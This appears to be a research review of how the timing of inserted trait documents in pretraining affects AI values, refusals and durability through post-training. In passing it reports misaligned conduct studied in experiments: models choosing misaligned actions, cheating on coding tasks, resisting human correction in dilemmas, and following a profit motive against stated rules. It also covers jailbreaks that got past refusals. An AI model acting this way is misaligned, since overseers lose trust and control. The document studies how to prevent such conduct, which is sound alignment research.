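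Liu and colleagues propose a "plasticity window", after which a model adapts less easily. The learning rate could explain part of the same result. It followed a cosine schedule, and if it fell to zero, the later code, weighted by learning rate, counted for only about half as much as the earlier code, even though there was more of it. The learning rate doesn't explain why, at the latest start, 80% code did worse than 10%. The abrupt change in the data may itself do harm.

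The size of the dataset may matter too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that including a large specialised dataset from the start of pretraining helps, even if this means repeating it, but that a small one works better later. The best time to insert a few thousand trait documents might therefore differ from the best time to insert several billion tokens of them.

### What could make the predictions fail

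Ordinary web text comes after any early insertion, and plenty of it is about AI. If that text agrees with the trait documents, it will renew their effect but also teach the control model the same trait, so the placements would differ little from each other or from the control. If it contradicts them, for instance with many stories about machines that deceive their makers, early documents should do even worse than the weights predict, and late ones should have a larger advantage. Researchers could separate these cases by removing text about AI from everything after the insertion. If early documents then did much better, contradiction would be the likely reason.

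If early documents instead shaped the model's internal representations, they would change behaviour as much as late ones, or more, even when the model no longer assigned them a higher probability than a control model did. The earlier experiment with exercises about piles of items showed roughly this effect for reasoning. In a trait experiment, an early advantage would be evidence of shaping only if it persisted under a different learning rate schedule, because a learning rate that falls throughout training already gives the first tenth of training more weight than the last.

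Post-training could also make the predictions wrong. In the weighted sum, any later stage multiplies the contributions of all earlier documents by the same factor. This can shrink the differences between placements but can't change their order, so the weighted sum couldn't explain a different order after post-training.

One possibility is persona binding, in which post-training links the assistant to a character that the model learned about in pretraining. If the trait documents helped to form that character, post-training might strengthen even a faint trace of them, and early placement could end up having nearly the same effect as late placement. All the placements would also score alike if post-training taught the same behaviour to every model directly, but in that case the control would score the same too.

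A test straight after post-training may also be too early to show the effect of pretraining data. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues mixed different shares of a music dataset into the pretraining of 135-million-parameter models, then trained all of them on the full dataset until they stopped improving. At that point, the models predicted music text almost equally well. After further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more of the music data in pretraining retained more of what they had learned. With the total amount of music data fixed, using all of it in post-training gave the best immediate result, but splitting it between pretraining and post-training gave the best retention.

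That experiment compared pretraining with post-training, so it doesn't show whether documents describing a trait work better early or late in pretraining. But it gives a reason to test models trained on these documents twice, once after post-training and again after fine-tuning on something unrelated. If early placement made the trait more durable, early and late placement could give the same result in the first test and different results in the second.

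## What happened when trait documents were placed at different points in pretraining?

In three experiments from 2026, the best placement depended on what the researchers tested and when. Documents placed late in pretraining had the largest effect on models tested right after pretraining. In one experiment, late documents also made models refuse harmful requests at least as reliably as earlier documents did. But when researchers tested the values of post-trained models, documents spread over the whole run worked about as well as late ones or much better.

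The "early" models kept training on trait documents until the end, so the experiments compare documents inserted throughout the run with documents inserted only in its later part. None of the experiments inserted documents early and then stopped, so the firmest prediction from the forgetting curves, that documents confined to the first tenth of training do worst, is still untested.

### What the researchers compared

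Tice and colleagues compared three placements of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, using 6.9-billion-parameter models that went through 50 billion tokens of midtraining after pretraining. One model trained on the documents in both stages, with 5 billion synthetic tokens in pretraining and 0.5 billion in midtraining. Another trained on them only in midtraining. For the third, the researchers took a finished base model and trained it on 1 billion more tokens, half of them synthetic and half repeated from midtraining. They call this the final 1% of training, although it is closer to 0.2%. They also tested all three placements with documents about AI systems that behave badly.

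The model with documents throughout had 11 times as many synthetic tokens as each of the other two, including the same midtraining documents as the midtraining-only model. Comparing it with the midtraining-only model therefore shows the effect of adding 5 billion earlier tokens, not of moving the same documents earlier.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, made the doses equal. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and smaller ones with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. For the larger models, another language model read about a tenth of the documents in the corpus and wrote a short reflection at a random point in each. The reflections average 53 tokens. They are in the first person and judge the text so far by a constitution, a written list of values whose 35 articles cover subjects such as honesty, harm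 and the use of power. An invented example, following a passage on how to read a colleague's private messages:

> I wouldn't help with this. She hasn't agreed to it, and the method only works if she never finds out.

Each reflection follows a special marker that also opens the assistant's turn after post-training. The reflections therefore show the assistant applying its values, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents describe AI systems from the outside.

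One model trained on reflections throughout. Another trained on ordinary text until the last stage, when the researchers reintroduced the annotated documents with their reflections. It had already trained on the documents, so this time it learned to predict only the reflections. Both models thus learned to predict the same tokens. A third model trained on reflections throughout and again at the end, so it saw each of them twice. Two controls had no reflections, and one of these did not train on predicting harmful documents.

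The late-only model and the model with reflections throughout are well matched, but not perfectly. The late-only model took about 19% more steps in total because its late stage took 72,895 steps instead of the usual 25,431. That stage was longer because each annotated document filled a whole sequence, mostly with padding.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead varied when safety data entered training. Each of its 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens, with only text rated safe until the safety data joined the mix. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings and context, conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and, in one set of runs, a tag that marks harmful text. It started after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never, and continued to the end, so a model that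 started at 60% saw far less of it than one that started at 0%. Most of this data teaches a model how to handle harmful subjects, and only the refusals come close to being trait documents.

### Tests straight after pretraining

The table shows how often Tice and colleagues' models chose the misaligned action in the scenarios that the synthetic documents covered. The last column gives results for post-trained models without a system prompt (a standing instruction such as "You are a helpful AI assistant").

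| Documents | Placement | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Well-behaved AI | Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Badly behaved AI | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Badly behaved AI | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2% | 44.6% |
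| Badly behaved AI | Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 73.5% | 45.7% |

In the base models, documents placed later had a larger effect in both directions. The extra final stage alone can't have caused this, because the rate fell when that stage used one set of documents and rose when it used the other. The order was the same on questions about situations that no synthetic document covered, where documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 39.6% to 5.9% when placed throughout, to 4.3% when placed in midtraining, and to 0.6% when placed in the final stage.

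Forgetting can explain why the final stage beat midtraining. Both stages had the same number of synthetic tokens and the same range of learning rates. The researchers raised the rate to three quarters of its pretraining peak before each stage and then lowered it to zero, so the final stage didn't start with a rate already close to zero. But the learning rates of all midtraining steps add up to about 1.3, compared with less than 0.03 for the final stage. A typical midtraining document was therefore followed by far more training, which gave the model more opportunity to forget it.

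The model with documents throughout did 3.2 percentage points worse than the midtraining-only model, with a combined standard error of about 1.4. Forgetting can't explain this, because the model had trained on the same midtraining documents plus 5 billion earlier tokens. If effects simply added up, it should have done at least as well. The difference may be chance, since the standard error covers only variation between prompt formats and the two models also trained on their ordinary data in a different order.

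Adding more synthetic tokens also seems to have stopped making much difference after a point. In most models, the rate of misaligned answers reached its final value fairly early in midtraining, so much less than half a billion synthetic tokens might have been enough. If so, the other 5 billion could have had little further effect on the results of this test.

Minder and colleagues found much smaller differences between base models. On a test of whether a model chooses the action that fits the constitution, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with reflections throughout pretraining scored 52.1% and the control scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a set of moral dilemmas, the model trained with reflections chose the risky option 2.8 points less often than the control.

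The different kinds of documents are a likely explanation. Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents for each scenario in their main test, and their prompts told the model it was an AI. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, and the researchers tested base models with plain text, without the chat format, so the test may not have elicited what the models had learned to write after the marker.

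One result from these base models suggests that early documents can make late ones more effective. The late stage lowered the rate of risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model with reflections throughout, but made little difference to the model previously trained only on ordinary text. The late stage would have had similar effects on both models if the effects of early and late documents simply added up.

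### Tests of values after post-training

Post-training changed the models' ranking in Tice and colleagues' experiment. The model trained on the documents throughout now gave the fewest misaligned answers (13.2%), followed by the final-stage model (15.2%) and the midtraining-only model (24.2%).

The two-point lead over the final stage is too small to be reliable, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points (from standard errors of 1.5 and 0.7 for the two rates). With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the rates were almost identical, at 9.3% and 9.4%.

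Other comparisons are a little more favourable to inserting documents throughout training. On questions that no document covered, the model trained this way led the final-stage model by 1.6 to 3.9 points across four system prompt settings. The researchers also trained a second set of models on data with most text about AI removed. In that set, the final-stage model did better without a system prompt, by 11.9% to 15.6% on the main questions, and worse under the other three settings.

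Across both sets of questions and both sets of models, placing documents throughout pretraining did better in 14 of 16 comparisons, but these comparisons involve only four models, each trained once. With 11 times the dose, placing documents throughout was at best slightly better than adding them at the very end.

Its lead over midtraining alone is more convincing, since it appears in all 16 comparisons. The 5 billion earlier tokens had no visible benefit in the base model, but after post-training the rate was 11 points lower with them. This might be because the model saw documents earlier or just because it saw more of them in total. Early documents can't be necessary for a lasting effect, because the final-stage model saw none and did almost as well.

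The documents about badly behaved AI complicate the case for early placement. They raised the rate of misaligned answers after post-training when placed late, but lowered it from 34.9% to 26.9% when placed throughout. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, but they have no firm explanation. They also found that the model given these documents throughout became less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of such documents in its data had not changed.

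Some of the benefit of early documents about good behaviour may therefore come from training the model on any account of AI systems in difficult situations, whether or not those systems behave well. On a rough reading of the table, this could account for 8 of the 22 points by which the documents lowered the rate after post-training, and the rest would depend on how the systems behave.

Minder and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for early placement. After post-training, the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections throughout scored 66.7% on the constitution test, compared with 55.2% for the control. On the 217 hardest questions, which a small reference model usually gets wrong without the constitution, it beat the late-only model by about 14 points.

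The gap was largest on the moral dilemmas, which came from an existing collection and were not part of training. In one, an AI system discovers that someone has fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report this, or hide it so that patients keep access to the drug. Across the dilemmas, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky option about 19 points less often than the late-only model and 18 points less often than the control, so adding reflections only late didn't help on this test.

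The models with reflections throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice as their top values, while the others put learning and creativity first, neither of which the constitution mentions. The researchers compared each ranking with the priorities that another language model had extracted from the constitution. The two models with early reflections ordered 75% and 65% of the value pairs the same way as the extracted priorities. The other models matched on 28% to 32% of pairs, and 50% would be expected by chance. With only 16 values, no single model's agreement differed significantly from chance.

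Early placement improved the average score but didn't help with every risk. On dilemmas about resisting correction by humans, a central concern in alignment research, the control without reflections made the fewest risky choices.

A 19-point difference is too large to come from the choice of questions, but the reported intervals don't include variation between training runs. Before the last stage, the five models of this size also came from only three training runs. The late-only model branched off from the ordinary control, and the model that saw the reflections twice branched off from the one with reflections throughout. So the good results of the two models with early reflections are not independent of each other, and neither are the weaker results of the control and the late-only model.

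The unusually long late stage probably didn't cause the late-only model's poor scores on values. The model that saw the reflections twice went through the same stage and kept its advantage.

### Tests of refusals

Minder and colleagues also tested the models with eight sets of harmful requests, many of them jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. All the models trained with reflections resisted better than the controls. Placing reflections late in pretraining worked at least as well as placing them throughout, and better in the 3-billion-parameter models. The researchers suggest that recent exposure strengthens the refusals that models learn in post-training.

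This fits the forgetting curves better than the results on values do. Refusing is also a narrower behaviour, and post-training taught it directly, since a tenth of the example conversations began with a safety-related prompt. A late document may only need to prepare the model for that training. The dilemmas required the model to apply general values to situations that neither the reflections nor the example conversations were written to cover.

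In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the best time to introduce the safety data depended on the method used to generate text. Ordinary sampling picked each token at random from the ten most likely. SafeBeam tracked ten possible continuations and discarded the half most likely to be followed immediately by the tag for harmful text.

| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
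|---|---|---|
| Base model, harmful prompts | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on school maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with computer-optimised endings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on the tag, so more training at predicting it should help. The researchers also trained linear probes to tell harmful text from safe text using the models' activations, and these worked best when the tags had been there from the start. But an earlier start also meant more tagged text, and the experiment can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. It also doesn't explain why SafeBeam resisted the optimised prompts best when tagging started later.

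With ordinary sampling, models that started safety training 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining often beat the one that started at 0%, so the larger amount of safety data can't have decided the result. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, and that safety training may otherwise teach it only shallow rules. This is possible, but chance differences between models could produce a similar pattern. Each pretraining run took 32 high-end processors about a week, and the reported error bands appear to cover only repeated sampling from one model per starting point.

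Waiting until the end to add the safety data was a poor option. The base model that never had this data was the least safe under ordinary sampling, even though all its training text was rated safe. A model apparently needs some exposure to harmful subjects, with guidance on how to treat them, to refuse well.

### Do the predicted weights fit?

The weights from the previous section would lead us to expect the close results that Sam and colleagues got from starting at 0% and 20%. In that section's example run, updates from the whole run make up 93% of the finished model's weighted average, while updates after the 20% point make up 88% and updates after the 60% point make up 59%. The good results from starting at 60% fit these weights less well, unless the last 40% of the run was enough to get most of the benefit.

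For the reflections, a more exact calculation is possible, because Minder and colleagues report their learning rates, weight decay and step counts. The learning rate stayed at 0.0002 for most of the run and then fell linearly to zero, with a weight decay of 0.1. For reflections throughout the larger model's 254,313 steps, the average weight is

(1 − e^−4.83) / 5.09 ≈ 0.20

where 4.83 is the weight decay times the sum of all learning rates, and 5.09 is what that product would be if the rate never fell. The same calculation gives the other values in the table, ignoring warm-up.

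| Model | Reflections throughout | Reflections only in the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Reflections spread throughout pretraining have more weight than late reflections in the smaller model, but late reflections have more weight in the larger one because its longer run gives early updates more time to shrink. Minimizer drift would also favour late reflections. Padding in the late stage would too, because it left fewer tokens to predict in each batch, so each reflection made up a larger share of them.

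Even as the weights shifted against early placement, its advantage over late placement grew from about 4 to 19 points on the dilemmas and from about 7 to 14 on the hardest constitution questions. The advantage stayed about the same on the full constitution test.

The learning rate schedule can't explain the early lead either, because the rate stayed constant until the last stage. This makes the experiment the best evidence so far that documents about values can shape a model in ways that forgetting curves don't measure.

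It is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the model with reflections throughout also trained on them near the end. Its advantage might come from seeing the reflections alongside the full range of ordinary training text, or from having them spread out rather than concentrated in one stage. Bergsma and colleagues also found that spreading their code-rich text evenly worked well. A run with reflections only in the first half would help separate these explanations.

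The growth with scale is also uncertain because it rests on two model sizes, and the larger model also had five times as much training text and about five times as many reflections. The smaller models could hardly do the tests. All five gave risky answers to 62.7% to 67.0% of the dilemmas and scored 26% to 37% on the constitution test, where guessing gives 25%. A benefit may have been present but too small to measure.

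### Why the experiments disagree

The main disagreement is about the effect of documents inserted late in pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that half a billion tokens at the very end had nearly the same effect after post-training as 11 times as many spread throughout. But Minder and colleagues found that late reflections had no effect on the dilemma results, even at equal doses.

Model size alone doesn't explain this, because early placement led by only about two points in the largest models, which had 6.9 billion parameters. Those models also used more computing power than the 3-billion-parameter ones, although they trained on less text per parameter (about 4 Chinchilla multiples, compared with 8).

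A low learning rate doesn't explain the results either, because Tice and colleagues raised the rate again before their late stages, and the late reflections started at the full pretraining rate. Neither experiment tested documents added when the rate is already close to zero, as might happen if developers added a few at the very end of a normal run.

The kind of document is a more likely cause. Tice and colleagues' documents describe an AI system in a situation, the choice it makes and why it rejects the alternative. This is very close to the test, so the model can learn it quickly. The late documents also worked on situations they didn't cover, but those questions had the same format and came from similar writing about AI risk. The reflections never present such a choice. To do well on the dilemmas, a model has to combine millions of short comments on other subjects into general priorities,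 which may take longer or require more varied surrounding text.

Other results also support the idea that documents work better when their content is closer to the test. Tice and colleagues tried midtraining on stories with kind or principled AI characters, which worked much less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. They suspect that too much of the stories' text is plot and scenery, or that models of this size can't generalize from everyday situations to dangerous ones.

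Post-training differed too. Minder and colleagues used example answers in the same style as the reflections, and the early lead on the dilemmas depended on this persona binding. Tice and colleagues used a standard set of conversations whose safety examples were mostly about misuse and had little to do with the risks in their documents. Their experiment therefore gives less information about what early documents can do when post-training builds on them.

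Both groups measured values by which multiple-choice answer a model preferred, so the early lead has not been shown in models that act over many steps. The researchers judged refusals from text the models had written.

### Choosing a placement

Documents placed late in training are far cheaper to test and revise. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training one of their models from scratch at about $35,000. The final stage would cost less than $100, judging by its share of the tokens. A developer can therefore try many versions of the documents on one base model and fix mistakes without starting again. Researchers can also work with larger models this way. Baines and colleagues took existing models with 12 and 27 billion parameters and the open model GLM-4.5-Air, and trained them on between 1 million and 1 billion more tokens after pretraining, although their experiments can't show whether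 earlier documents would have worked better.

Neither placement was clearly better for general ability. Tice and colleagues' models averaged 49% accuracy on seven capability tests without synthetic documents, 47% with late ones and 45% with documents throughout. Minder and colleagues, however, saw a small drop in the larger models that went through the late stage. Sam and colleagues found the highest average with the earliest start, at 37.2%, compared with 35.6% for the start at 60%. With so few training runs, these differences may be due to chance.

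The case for starting early rests mainly on the reflections. In the only experiment with equal doses, late placement failed on the test furthest from the training data. That kind of test matters most if developers can't foresee every situation an AI system will face. If the advantage of early placement grows with scale, small experiments will also understate it, and a developer who waits for proof at full size would have to repeat pretraining to benefit.

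A developer training a model from scratch can place documents both throughout pretraining and at the end. The model trained this way kept the advantage of early placement on values and matched the late-only model's resistance to jailbreaks, although it saw every reflection twice. A developer starting from an existing base model can only place documents late, and the results so far suggest using ones that closely match the desired behaviour.

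## Does the effect of inserted documents survive post-training?

A model's memory of an inserted text can survive post-training almost unchanged, but traits learned from inserted documents persist less reliably. After fine-tuning on a few examples of the opposite behaviour, a model may still recall and endorse the rules in its training documents but stop following them. Documents about values had their clearest effect when the post-training data expressed the same values in the same style.

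### What happens to the text

Banaei and colleagues post-trained both of their OLMo 2 models with the official recipe, using the same data in the same order. The recipe ends with two stages of reinforcement learning, the first on mathematics and instruction-following and the second on mathematics alone. The table shows the average effect of a single exposure after each step and the AUC for telling inserted documents from their held-out partners.

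| After | Effect (nats per token) | Share of midtraining effect | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

The effect rose again during preference optimisation. The researchers had excluded documents that overlapped with the post-training data, so the model can't have relearned the text, which means part of the earlier drop was not forgetting. Fine-tuning on conversations seems to have shrunk the differences between the two models' probabilities, and preference optimisation partly reversed this.

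Although the average effect was stable, the effects of individual documents changed considerably. Across pairs, the effect after reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.32 with the effect before post-training. The AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for Stack Exchange posts but rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, for scientific papers. These changes may matter little for trait documents, because thousands of them produce the trait together.

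Further midtraining erased much more of the documents' effect than post-training did. After another 8 to 13 billion tokens of the midtraining mix, the average effect of a document had fallen to 39% of its first measured value. Post-training usually covers far fewer tokens at lower learning rates, so it changes the parameters less. Its conversations and maths problems also differ greatly from scientific papers and encyclopedia pages, and may interfere less with what the model learned from those documents.

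These explanations are hypotheses, because Banaei and colleagues didn't vary the amount, content or learning rate of post-training. The most fragile part of the memory may also have disappeared before midtraining ended. To find out whether the kind of text matters, researchers could train a copy of the model on ordinary text, with learning rates that add up to the same total as in post-training.

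### Rules that a model knows but doesn't follow

Baines and colleagues tested how well a trait survives post-training, using their fictional charter for dispatching trading ships. Under the charter, dispatchers choose among qualified crews by rules that ignore price, starting with which crew has made the fewest runs that year. One set of documents describes AI dispatchers that follow the charter, and another describes AI dispatchers that maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew.

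After midtraining on one of these sets or on unrelated text, each model was trained on 100 million tokens of general instruction tuning data and then on 8,192 examples of the dispatching task. In the standard version of these examples, the crew selected under the charter was always the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with both motives.

The researchers then tested GLM-4.5-Air on cases where the motives conflict, and it usually acted as the documents described. It followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on as many tokens of profit documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

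This result is less dramatic than the 2% figure makes it look. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 showed the model during fine-tuning what to do when the motives conflicted, and they had the same format as the test. But most of the documents' effect also disappeared when the evidence was balanced, with 10% of the examples favouring the charter and 10% favouring profit. More midtraining helped only a little.

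The model still knew and endorsed the charter about as well as before. In a test with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, telling the model to follow the charter by name made no significant difference, and only listing the rules in the prompt did.

The researchers also tested whether documents can teach rules that fine-tuning never demonstrates. Here all the fine-tuning examples followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. On cases that depended on the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time when it had been trained on the charter documents and 19% when it had not. The Gemma model improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions.

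In a second setting, which used an invented version of Python, models followed the undemonstrated rules less and less as fine-tuning went on. This is a serious limitation, because developers want trait documents partly to cover situations they can't demonstrate.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning on the same task and no written reasoning. For this test, the researchers trained a base model on the documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the public post-trained version. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that beliefs transplanted this way take hold in the post-trained model.

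When the model could reason before answering, it sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the charter documents, then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This may be because the cheapest crew always earned the reward in training, and comparing prices is much easier than applying the charter.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition, in an invented and fairly simple world. General instruction tuning used only a tenth of the tokens in its full recipe, so the experiments provide better evidence about the effects of conflicting examples than about those of long post-training.

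### Longer post-training and other traits

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test with much heavier post-training. The researchers started with a base model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI systems, trained another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. This post-training included no safety training, which could have reinforced or hidden the documents' effect.

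On multiple-choice questions like those the documents were based on, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In tests of chat answers, the models trained on the two kinds of documents mostly performed similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On tasks where a model acts over several steps, such as coding problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

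After reasoning post-training, the effect survived on questions close to the documents but was hard to find elsewhere. This supports a narrower conclusion than the researchers' own, which is that the effects tend to disappear. Post-training may have erased the trait in other situations, or the trait may never have extended to them. The chat results also suggest that the documents worked partly by making the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent, whether the AI systems in them behaved well or badly.

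The effect of inserted documents survives better when later training agrees with them. Researchers at Anthropic trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of aligned behaviour. At every amount of fine-tuning, these models misbehaved less in agent tests than models that had only been fine-tuned. This shows that the documents still helped after a good deal of consistent training, but not that their effect would survive training that conflicts with them.

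Other studies that Baines and colleagues cite also report mixed results. In *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about a constitution improved behaviour in unfamiliar agent tests and that the benefit could last through reinforcement learning. In *Constitutional midtraining* (2026), Cho and colleagues found benefits in several settings, but weaker benefits when models were under pressure. In *Inoculation midtraining with learned neologisms* (2026), O'Brien and colleagues found that they could influence what models learned from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the results depended on training settings and cues in the prompt.

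Even unrelated training can remove a trait that a model has learned from a small number of documents. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that link being a helpful AI assistant with compassion for animals. Another language model judged answers to 26 open-ended questions about animal welfare. Training on the documents led to a score of 77%, compared with 40% after training on questions and answers with similar content. The advantage disappeared after instruction tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples.

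The comparison of formats is uneven, because the documents contained 5.1 million tokens to learn from and the answers only 0.19 million. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters rather than the whole model. A trait learned from hundreds of millions of tokens might fade more slowly, so the result mainly shows that agreement right after midtraining may not last.

### Binding the assistant to a character

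Persona binding, in which post-training links the assistant to a character learned in pretraining, may explain why a trait survives post-training in some experiments and not in others. If so, documents about a well-behaved character would help only when post-training links the assistant to that character.

Minder and colleagues tested this on their models trained on first-person reflections. Their usual post-training data was 300,000 conversations. The language model that had written the reflections also wrote the assistant's answers, following the same constitution. For comparison, they kept the prompts but used the original answers from public datasets.

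Early reflections improved choices in the moral dilemmas only when the post-training answers matched them. Matching answers could teach the constitution's values even to a model without reflections, so the researchers subtracted the improvement they produced in such a model. The remaining benefit was large on the dilemmas but much smaller on the constitution test and on resistance to jailbreaks. Using the same marker for the assistant's turn in post-training as in pretraining made little difference, so the content and style of the answers mattered more than the marker.

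In another test, the researchers post-trained the models without any conversations that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave them prompts that called for that article. They repeated this for five articles. The model with early reflections cited the missing article 21% as often, on average, as it did after full post-training, while the model without reflections never cited it. Some effect of pretraining therefore carried over to the assistant even without post-training examples of citing the article. But the charter experiment shows that citing an article is much easier than acting on it.

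The researchers then trained each finished model on 60,000 examples of educational chemistry text. Every model got worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but the two models with early reflections still scored higher than the others. The models could no longer reliably answer with a single letter, so the researchers supplied the start of each answer. Refusals held up less well. In one set of direct harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection.

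Adding 3,000 safety conversations from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry examples, brought the success rate back to about 2% and restored the models' scores on values. A developer who controls later fine-tuning can therefore prevent much of the loss with a small amount of safety data. This helps little with open models, which other people can fine-tune as they like.

When the researchers changed the marker for the assistant's turn at test time only, refusals broke down but the results on values hardly changed. Refusals may depend on cues that post-training attaches to the assistant's role, whereas the values seem to influence the model more widely. Minder and colleagues leave open whether persona binding survives reinforcement learning, which would be a harder test than chemistry text.

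### Can early exposure make a trait more durable?

In the music experiment described earlier, models forgot less of their post-training data during later fine-tuning if pretraining had already included some of it. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* reports the same pattern in models with 1 billion parameters for instruction-following, which is closer to a trait than music is. The benefit held across a wide range of post-training settings and learning rates. Mixing a little general text into post-training, or randomly switching off parts of the network during it, often reduced forgetting further.

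The researchers explain the benefit with a simple network that has two layers of weights. For a single feature of the data, the network multiplies the input by two weights, a and b, and the right value for their product is β. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is (ab − β)²/2, and each training step changes the weights by

Δa = −η b(ab − β)

Δb = −η a(ab − β)

If a and b are both zero, neither changes, so post-training can't strengthen a feature that the network didn't begin to learn in pretraining. The network has to fit the new data by changing features that it also uses for other text, and later fine-tuning changes those features again. If pretraining included some of the new data, a and b are already above zero, so post-training can strengthen a separate feature. Later fine-tuning on data that doesn't involve this feature doesn't change it.

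In a real language model, few weights are exactly zero, different kinds of text share many features, and weight decay shrinks even the weights that later data never uses. The theory gives a possible mechanism, but the language model experiments don't show that it is the right one.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports a related benefit from including fine-tuning data in pretraining. The study mixed 300 million tokens of music, chemistry or mathematical proofs into the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models, repeating the data many times, and then fine-tuned the models on the same data until they stopped improving. Their final loss on unseen text of the same kind was 0.8% to 2.0% lower than that of models that saw the data only in fine-tuning. They also lost less general knowledge, because they started fine-tuning closer to the goal and needed smaller changes.

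Replaying general text during fine-tuning did not make up for a lack of early exposure. Even with 10% general text in the fine-tuning mix, a model that first saw the music data in fine-tuning did worse than one that had seen it in pretraining and was fine-tuned without replay. But early exposure also meant more exposure overall. A model whose pretraining mix was 5% special data saw that data about 33 times before fine-tuning began. The music experiment with a fixed amount of data is therefore better evidence that timing itself matters.

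If traits work the same way, early documents would make a trait more durable by reducing how much post-training has to change. Tice and colleagues also cite evidence of "alignment elasticity", models' tendency to return to behaviour learned in pretraining when training continues. The chemistry test supports this idea for values, where the early lead lasted, but not for refusals. Both studies of early exposure mainly measured how well models predict text, and neither tested reinforcement learning.

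### How far memory and behaviour can come apart

In the charter experiment, two models with nearly the same knowledge of the charter differed by 77 percentage points in how often they followed it. With the reflections, the same base model, with the same memory of its training documents, made better choices in the dilemmas after post-training on one set of answers but not after post-training on another. A developer therefore can't tell from a document's log-likelihood gain, or from a model's answers about its rules, whether the model will follow those rules. These measures show only that the model retained something from the documents that post-training can build on.

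There is less evidence for the opposite case, in which a trait outlasts any memory of the documents that taught it. The early lead on values survived chemistry training, but some memory of the reflections may have survived too. To separate the two, researchers would have to measure both the model's behaviour and the likelihood it assigns to trait documents at the same checkpoints throughout post-training. The behavioural tests would need to include situations where following the trait has a downside, because the charter model failed in those situations.
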